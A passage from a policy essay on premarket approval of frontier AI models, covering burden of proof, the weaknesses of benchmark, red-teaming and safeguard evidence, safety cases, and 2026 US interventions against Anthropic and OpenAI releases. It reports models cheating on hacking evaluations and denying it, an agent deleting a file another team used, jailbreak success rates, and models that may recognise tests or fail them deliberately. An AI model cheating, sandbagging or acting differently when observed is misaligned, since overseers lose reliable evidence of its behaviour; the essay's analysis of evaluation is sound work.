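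Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, extends the argument to more recent cases. He finds that easier rules for generic drugs discouraged some innovation but did more good by increasing competition, and that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. The vaccines are a good argument for quick review but a poor one for abolishing review, because their makers had tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers.

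Critics of AI licensing draw heavily on this history. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) cites the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The paper cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, and suggests that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm because the whole economy would use it.

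The comparison is imperfect because a patient waiting for the first drug of its kind has to go without, while people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the previous one and lose only the improvement between the two.

METR's study gives a rough idea of that loss. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). At that pace, a 30-day wait would hold back as much progress as Anthropic used to make in 57 days, or between 45 and 84 days across the interval. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which would reduce the 57 days to 42. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers,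 so progress on messier work may be slower.

The loss from those 57 days doesn't build up from one release to the next. Suppose a developer releases a model every 90 days and each one has to wait 30. Each model is still the newest for 90 days, but that period starts and ends a month later. If a year of progress at the old pace made models 30% more useful, users would be missing roughly 5% of a model's value at any time, the figure in the table above. With a 90-day wait, they would lose about three times as much. The developer could still use the model for its own research during the wait, which limits the loss but leaves any dangers inside the company unaddressed.

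Review could hold back more progress in the future. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects AI to speed up researchers more as it improves. If the pace of progress doubled again, a 30-day review would hold back 114 days' worth of progress. New dangers would presumably arrive faster too, so this is a reason to hire enough reviewers to finish early rather than to drop the review.

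Delay also harms security, because the people who defend computer systems get the model later. The remedy is to let them use it during the wait, as Warner's July bill would for operators of critical infrastructure. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts early access for defenders as reasonable.

### Large firms and foreign models

Producing evidence costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $20 million safety study would add 2% to a $1 billion training budget but 40% to a $50 million one. An approval rule could also protect established companies, as the chemical backlog did, by keeping their older products on sale while newcomers wait.

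Belfield answers that few companies can afford training runs above his threshold, and that compliance would cost them little compared with the training. If dangerous models become cheap to train, the regulator could pay for smaller developers' tests without changing the default. A small developer would still have to wait but would not need a large firm's budget.

Foreign competition is a harder objection. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models and that anyone will be able to download those with open weights. American companies would bear the cost of review, while determined criminals would get similar abilities elsewhere.

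The decision model can account for this. In the trillion-dollar example, if more than about half the harm would happen anyway through a foreign model, it becomes better to put the burden on the government than on the developer. But this assumes that foreign models replace the harm and none of the benefit. If law-abiding users also switch to them, those users lose less from a refusal. If the harm a refusal prevents and the benefit it takes away fall by the same share, the ranking of the two rules doesn't change. American developers would still lose the sales, and users might end up with weaker safeguards. Mulligan makes a similar point about patients who turn to treatments outside the FDA's control while they wait for approved ones.

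If the best foreign model is six months behind, blocking an American model's release delays the danger by six months, and software companies could use that time to fix flaws.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

No developer of a general-purpose model could meet Hassett's standard of "proven safe". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reasonably asks what safety means, who defines it and how long the proof would take. The rules for medical devices and nuclear reactors avoid this problem by requiring "reasonable assurance" and defining what the company must give assurance about. An AI law could likewise require reasonable assurance about a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and ignore the rest of what the model does.

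Leaving the burden of proof undefined is worse for developers than assigning it to either side. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, the company found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody knew what would make the models safe enough to release. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted, so in practice it had to persuade officials. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval, but thinks that under a formal process officials would at least give reasons and developers could appeal.

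A sensible law would assign the burden of proof according to the danger. Every frontier developer would have to produce the required evidence before any waiting period began. For the few irreversible dangers that could kill many people, the developer would also have to persuade the regulator that the model was safe before releasing it. For all other dangers, the government would have to show by the deadline that the model was dangerous, or allow its release. Putting the burden on the government in these cases would be easier to defend in court, because a government that licenses speech normally has to justify each refusal.

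## What evidence could a release decision rest on?

Assigning the burden of proof helps only if the side that carries it can produce suitable evidence. Drug and device regulators look for studies with a defined use, an outcome measure agreed in advance, a comparison group, and test subjects who resemble the eventual users. Most studies of AI models lack at least one of these.

### What makes a trial convincing

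The FDA judges a device by how well it works for its intended uses in its target population. IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, suited that approach well because it had one use and its maker tested it on patients in primary care. A primary care clinic that bought it could therefore expect similar results.

Choosing the outcome measure in advance guards against mistaking luck for a real effect. If a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A company that chose its measure afterwards could report only the successes. The drug rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) therefore call for a trial's written plan to state its objectives and describe its proposed methods of analysis. They also call for a valid comparison with a control, since many patients recover without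 treatment.

For devices, the agency must also commit in writing to the type of evidence it will accept. The U.S. Code (2010) requires it to do so within 30 days of meeting the applicant, and to consider the least burdensome way of showing that the device works. An AI developer would benefit from the same commitment, because a regulator could otherwise require a new test after seeing the results of the old one.

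### How the evidence on AI models compares

| Evidence | Is the use defined? | Is the outcome measure clear in advance? | What is the comparison? | Do the test subjects resemble real users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Yes, but one skill at a time | The score is, but often not the score that should block a release | Other models or human experts | Usually no users take part |
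| Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave | A list of forbidden behaviours | Yes, if the organisers define a successful attack | Other models facing the same attackers | Partly; contestants may be less determined than criminals |
| Studies of novices | One dangerous project, or a harmless stand-in for it | Yes, if the researchers fix it beforehand | Novices without the model | Partly; volunteers may lack a criminal's patience |
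| Safeguard tests | A set of dangerous requests | Yes, usually refusal or failure | Older or rival models | Only as far as the attacks resemble those of real users |
| Records of staged access | Whatever the first users do | Often not | Often none | No, if the developer vetted them |

The first column is the hardest to fix. A regulator has to consider misuse as well as intended uses, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

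Studies of novices are the evidence most like a drug trial. Researchers give one group of untrained people a model and another group only ordinary internet access, set both the same task and compare how many succeed. But estimates from small groups are imprecise. If 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it, the success rate has doubled, yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 24. The regulator could see a possible disaster in the same result that the developer describes as no proven effect.

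Staged access produces evidence from real work, but the users are unusual. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, it could learn how often the model made mistakes and how well it found software flaws. Anthropic could learn much less about misuse, because it had chosen companies with good reason to fix the flaws.

Red-teaming contests test models against people who are trying to break them. Gray Swan (2025), a security startup, ran one with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Such contests are good for ranking models but are a poorer guide to what a well-funded team could do if it spent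 months on a single model.

Safeguard tests raise a similar problem, because users can keep trying. OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In outside tests by Gray Swan, attacks on the later GPT-6.2 Astra got past its safeguards 1.4% of the time when seeking help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had higher rates, at 5.7% and 6.2%.

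If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance of success on each one would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. In practice, attackers learn from their failed attempts, which improves their odds, but a developer that monitors its service can ban them before the fiftieth try. A regulator would therefore need to know how quickly the developer catches persistent attackers, as well as how often a single attack works. It would also need to know whether the answers helped the attacker.

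### A cyber test that two models always beat

Some of the clearest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from test results that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

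Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. If the 12 runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test was above 78%.

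That was a big advance in eight months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AI Security Institute test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Three features of the December test limit what can be concluded from it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

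Testing without safeguards would be right for a model with published weights, because users could remove the safeguards themselves, but it overstates what a customer could do with a model on OpenAI's servers. The lack of defenders also makes the model look more capable, since a good security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The setup error makes it harder to say how the model would do against a real network. But if all three models had the same head start, the error can't explain why two always succeeded and the third always failed.

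A regulator could therefore conclude that the underlying model can attack a fairly well-protected network unaided, but not that the public version would let a criminal do so.

The test has also become less useful, because once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't show whether the next model is better. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A regulator with 30 or 45 days to review each model would need harder tests ready before the models arrived.

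### Why failure proves less than success

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that it can't, but the testers may also have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a badly worded request, or it may have failed by chance. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate in the April test was 30%, testers who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

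Different tests of the same model can also give different impressions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but solved none in the Elite category. The Elite result shows only what the model did with the tools and time Irregular allowed it, and the same model beat Zero Energy in every completed run. A developer could nonetheless cite the Elite result as evidence that the model was safe.

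Successes can mislead too, because models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked every run for cheating. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from a file in the testing system. Strict warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with the warnings.

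Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a review in which NIST, the US standards institute, detected cheating in 0.3% of records from one hacking benchmark. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but NIST also warned that its review could have missed cases.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has found cheating in all its capability evaluations and that cheating can make a model appear to have a capability it lacks. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in the institute's hacking tests and that most did not admit it when asked.

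Successes are still better evidence than failures, because testers can see how the model succeeded by reading the record of the run, but can't conclude from a failed run that no other approach would have worked.

Cheating is also a hazard in itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's tracker, which tests AI agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

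That difference is too large to be luck, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do at work, and repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such habits carry over to more serious work. That is plausible, but a benchmark of ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

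Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model doesn't fail in 3,000 trials, the test shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The model could still fail 10,000 times a year if users made 10 million similar requests. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no failures.

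The calculation assumes that the 3,000 requests are independent, which is generous. If they were 100 rewordings of each of 30 attacks, and the model treated every rewording alike, the test would amount to only 30 independent trials and the limit would be about 10%. The calculation also assumes that users behave like the testers, but an attacker who finds a request that works will send it again and tell others.

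Test results are also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Patients can't make a drug look safer by realising that they are in a trial, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to behave similarly without anyone intending it, and some models have already written in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

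Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are informative, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence about real use. The same doubt applies to capability tests, because a model that recognised one could fail it deliberately.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with anonymised records of real use. The comparison is more convincing but only works once people are using the model, which is a good reason to begin with limited access.

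### Safety cases

No single test covers all these gaps, so some researchers propose that developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. An influential early proposal for frontier models came from Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into four parts, illustrated here with their own sketch:

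- The scope sets out the model, its safeguards and who can use it. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can.
- The objective sets the acceptable risk. In the sketch, the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million.
- The argument explains why the model meets the objective. In the sketch, the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries.
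- The evidence supports each step, for example with capability tests, red-teaming and expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so it suits a regime in which the developer bears the burden of proof. It also requires the developer to say why a test result matters. If a model scores 12% on a biology test, the developer has to explain why a model with that score couldn't help anyone cause an epidemic, rather than leave the regulator to guess what the score means.

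The sketch also allows for later improvement by adding a margin for a year of better tools and prompts, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computation. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is a sensible answer to the weakness of negative results, because a model that fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task is still some way from being dangerous.

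But a safety case can't be stronger than its evidence. By the formula above, directly demonstrating a risk below one in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster. The developer has to argue instead that the model lacks the necessary capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's developer could no longer argue that about cyberattacks, so it would have to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for much more dangerous systems. They also accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners consider them effective.

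Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise how AI researchers have adapted the safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In aviation and other safety-critical industries, engineers develop the safety case from the start of the design until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and that tests are only one part of the argument. They also found an AI template that supported the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument.

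The criticism is fair, although an AI developer can offer less evidence than an engine maker, because no known training method reliably produces a safe model. The developer can still point to some design decisions, such as removing detailed virology from the training data. Evidence of that removal would support a claim that the model can't help make a pathogen, and unlike a refusal test, it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves when it's being observed. A regulator should ask for the first draft before training begins.

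### Four possible standards

The law would also have to say how good the evidence must be. GPT-6.2 Astra is a convenient example because outsiders have published so much about it.

Requiring general-purpose models to be "proven safe", in Hassett's phrase, would amount to banning them, because even a million trials without a failure can't show that the failure rate is zero, and they cover only the conditions tested.

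Developers can meet the standard for devices and reactors, "reasonable assurance", for some models and some dangers. A developer could meet it for biological weapons if its model failed far easier tasks by a wide margin and had not been trained on the most dangerous material. For GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, the assurance would have to come from safeguards, monitoring and limits on who can use the model. Those measures might be enough to guard against ordinary cybercrime. But if safeguards still fail in 1% or 2% of attempts, they seem unlikely to be enough against a danger where one successful attack might kill thousands.

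The evidence is best suited to showing that a model is "no worse than available models". Testers can run both models on the same tasks, and a flaw in the test that affects both equally matters less. The choice of measure could decide the result. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both beat Zero Energy in every completed run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was no worse by success rate, but it was much worse by cost because it spent only about 40% as much as GPT-6 Astra. The regulator would need to choose the measure in advance and guard against many small increases adding up.

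The last standard is "below a stated danger threshold". OpenAI calls its threshold of this kind Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's early tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra reached this threshold. The Zero Energy results then supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it.

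OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with safeguards. A legal threshold would therefore need to specify whether it applied to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards. It would also need a rule for uncertain cases such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. A law that blocked only models shown to be above the threshold would have allowed GPT-6 Astra's release, while a law that allowed only models shown to be below the threshold would have blocked it.

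A regulator could combine the threshold with reasonable assurance. It would first test the model without its safeguards and allow release if the model was well below the threshold. A model near or above the threshold could be released only if its safeguards provided reasonable assurance. A developer that planned to publish the weights could not qualify this second way, because no safeguard could be relied on to survive publication.

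### Secret tests and published ones

Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Secrecy prevents models from looking up the answers, as many did in Kouremetis's study, and developers from training on them. It also lets officials include weaknesses in real power grids or military systems, which they could hardly publish.

If a benchmark is classified, outsiders can't find its mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its setup error and published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so readers can discount the results accordingly. A similar error in a classified benchmark could lead the government to wrongly block or release a model, and the developer might never learn why. Classification would also make it harder for other researchers to repeat the test.

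A government can get most of the benefit of secret test questions without classifying them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes its methods and each model's scores. A government could do the same when testing for most dangers, and classify only tests that reveal weaknesses in real systems. It could let outside experts with security clearance check those tests, and give the developer a redacted record of what its own model did.

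Test results can come out too late. The UK institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13 but published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A short delay can protect companies while they fix flaws, but customers deciding whether to trust a model need at least a summary on the day it is released.

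## How much discretion should the reviewer have?

Test results are rarely enough to decide whether the public should have access to a model. Someone still has to decide how serious a failed safeguard is and who may use the model while the developer fixes it. A law can tie those decisions to published criteria or leave them largely to officials' discretion. Since June 2026, the US government has made several such decisions about frontier models, with almost no published rules to guide them.

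### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable was public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

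Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and they feared that hostile users could use it to reach Fable's hacking abilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such narrow failures would halt nearly all new releases if the standard applied to every developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down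 the problem, but the government published no assessment that outsiders could use to check the company's account.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal testers examine future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Fable also came back with stricter safeguards, which passed more requests to weaker models. These conditions may all have been sensible, but no published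 rule had required Anthropic to meet them.

### GPT-5.6 and the lists of approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reports that the administration's reason was the similarity of the model's cyber capabilities to those of Mythos. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

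OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a programme that gave selected organisations access to its most capable cyber models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

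### The secret framework and the September accord

In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for, but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

From the outside, later reviews seem to have been gentler. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on September 3 that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra and asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already chosen to slow the release to add safety tests. Business users in its partner programme got the model first,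 and both versions blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

By September 29 OpenAI had also decided to withhold a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). It then launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own testers' findings. If American officials also reviewed that model, the public cannot tell what standard they applied, because the framework is secret.

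Also on September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) wrote that day in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce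 them.

Outside auditors could find weaknesses that a company has missed or would rather ignore. But the accord commits only the companies, so officials remain as free as before to ask for a delay, choose the customers or impose export controls.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. It argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The libertarian Cato Institute reached almost the same conclusion, calling the process a licensing system in disguise. Both point out that Trump's order had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the government acted against Anthropic.

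The charge fits June and July well. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. Anthropic had reportedly refused an informal request to withdraw Fable. A developer will usually wait for permission if refusing a request may bring an order, so a model stays unreleased while the government is silent, as it does under premarket approval. The evidence for the autumn is weaker. If the government asks for no changes, it may have a real veto and have found nothing wrong, or it may be giving advice that a developer could ignore. Outsiders could tell which only from the framework or from a refusal.

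The government's legal authority for the June order is a separate question from whether such a system is a good idea. Officials at the FDA and the EPA also make difficult judgements, and nobody expects a statute to settle them all in advance, but those agencies have to explain their decisions more fully.

### How other reviewers are kept in check

| Limit | FDA approval of devices | EPA registration of pesticides | NRC licensing of reactors | US review of AI models in 2026 |
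|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Public: no unreasonable adverse effects | Public: adequate protection | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Deadline | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | Varies by type of application, under a published schedule | 18 months for a new reactor | 30 days for voluntary testing; no public deadline for lifting a restriction |
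| Written reasons | A summary of the scientific rationale | Reasons for any refusal, which the EPA must publish | A written decision | No public requirement |
| Outside experts | Advisory panels, at the FDA's choice for most devices | A scientific panel, mainly for cancellations and new rules | An independent advisory committee | No public requirement |
| Appeal | A senior official, an expert committee or hearing, then a federal court | An agency hearing, then a federal court | A hearing, the Commission, then a federal court | No published procedure |

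Public criteria still leave room for discretion, since "reasonable" and "adequate" can mean many things, but a company can use them to see which argument to make. A device maker can argue that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a judge can ask whether the FDA considered that. Anthropic, by contrast, had to guess whether it needed to show that the jailbreak was narrow, that other models could do the same, or that it had repaired the fault.

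An appeal needs a decision-maker whom the company can identify. Device law gives a company 30 days to ask a more senior FDA official to review a significant decision. If the company doesn't ask for a meeting, the official must answer within 45 days of the request. In June, Lutnick signed the order, Bessent had received Amazon's complaint, and officials from two other offices were holding technical meetings. Axios reports that one of those officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, openly disagreed with Bessent over who should lead. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Trump's order had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the tests.

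Even an agency with all these limits can come under political pressure. In 2011 the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner publicly explained why the scientific evidence supported wider sale. In 2013, twelve years after campaigners first petitioned the FDA, a federal judge drew on the agency's record to find the refusal politically motivated and ordered the change. Written reasons made it possible to prove the interference, but an AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended.

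### Changing the evidence after companies apply

Courts defer heavily to agencies on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), applicants complained that the FDA had changed the test after they applied, and AI developers might easily have the same complaint about their regulator.

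Under a 2009 law, a new tobacco product needs the FDA's approval, and the agency must refuse unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". After extending the law to e-cigarettes, the FDA indicated in guidance and meetings that applicants might not need long-term studies. Two makers of e-cigarette liquids in dessert and fruit flavours applied in 2020. The FDA refused them in 2021 because they had no strong evidence that the extra help their flavours gave adult smokers, compared with tobacco-flavoured products, outweighed the attraction to young people. It gave randomised trials and studies that follow users over time as examples of such evidence.

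The makers argued that the FDA had told them one thing and then required another. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers how far people had relied on the old position. The Court found that the FDA had not really changed its position on scientific evidence, because its guidance had never promised that any particular kind of study would be enough.

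The makers had a stronger argument about marketing. The FDA had stressed the importance of their plans for keeping the products away from children, then refused the applications without reading those plans. The agency argued that reading them would have made no difference. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that was true and sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider.

The ruling gives an agency a reason to keep its guidance vague, because specific commitments are easier to break. Vague guidance would be a serious problem for AI, where reviewers will often want to add a test late. It would be better to give developers a binding written statement of the evidence required, which device makers can already get from the FDA. An AI regulator could still depart from its statement if it discovered a new danger, but it would have to name the danger and explain why the agreed tests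 missed it.

### The case for a free hand

The best argument for wide discretion is that nobody can list the dangers in advance. Suppose Congress had passed a law in April 2026 restricting any model that could complete the simulated attack Claude Mythos Preview had just completed. By December the strongest models could pass a much harder test, so the April test would no longer have helped officials decide which of them needed tighter control. Congress could hardly have amended the law every few months, so someone else has to be able to change the tests.

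Speed also matters, because a regulator that had to consult the public first would act too late if a jailbreak really did give a model's hundreds of millions of users access to its hacking abilities. Some evidence also has to stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak would show people how to use it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute.

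Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that Anthropic had advertised its model as a kind of weapon and the government had believed it. A developer's own warnings are good evidence of danger, but Anthropic's warnings were about the model without safeguards, and the dispute was about how well Fable's safeguards worked.

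These arguments justify discretion over some decisions more than others. New threats are a reason to let officials choose the tests and act quickly in an emergency, but not to let them withhold an explanation for months afterwards. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish a jailbreak, but the developer needs the details more than anyone, because it can't fix a fault that officials will describe only in conversation. Judges can also read classified evidence in private.

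### Favouritism and retaliation

A short delay can give a competitor a large advantage. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and each expects a better product to replace its own after 90 days. If officials clear one model at once and hold the other for 30 days, the first developer faces no competition from the second for a third of that period. Officials can therefore decide which developer wins without refusing either model or even giving an unfair reason for the delay.

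Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other, or who delays a company that competes with one his family has invested in. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but the cases are still a fair test of the system because nobody outside a secret framework would find out.

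A more immediate suspicion is that the June order was retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way.

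The public record leaves unclear whether the government restricted Anthropic's Fable out of real concern about hacking or because of a grudge. Two weeks later, the government restricted GPT-5.6 for much the same reason, although it was on better terms with OpenAI. The two interventions also lasted a similar time, 18 days for Fable and 12 for GPT-5.6. That suggests the concern was real. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept its existing products running, while Anthropic got a legal order that took a released model away from its customers. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily could explain that difference, but so could a grudge. It would be much easier to tell which if the government had given written reasons at the time and applied them to both companies.

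### Capture by the industry

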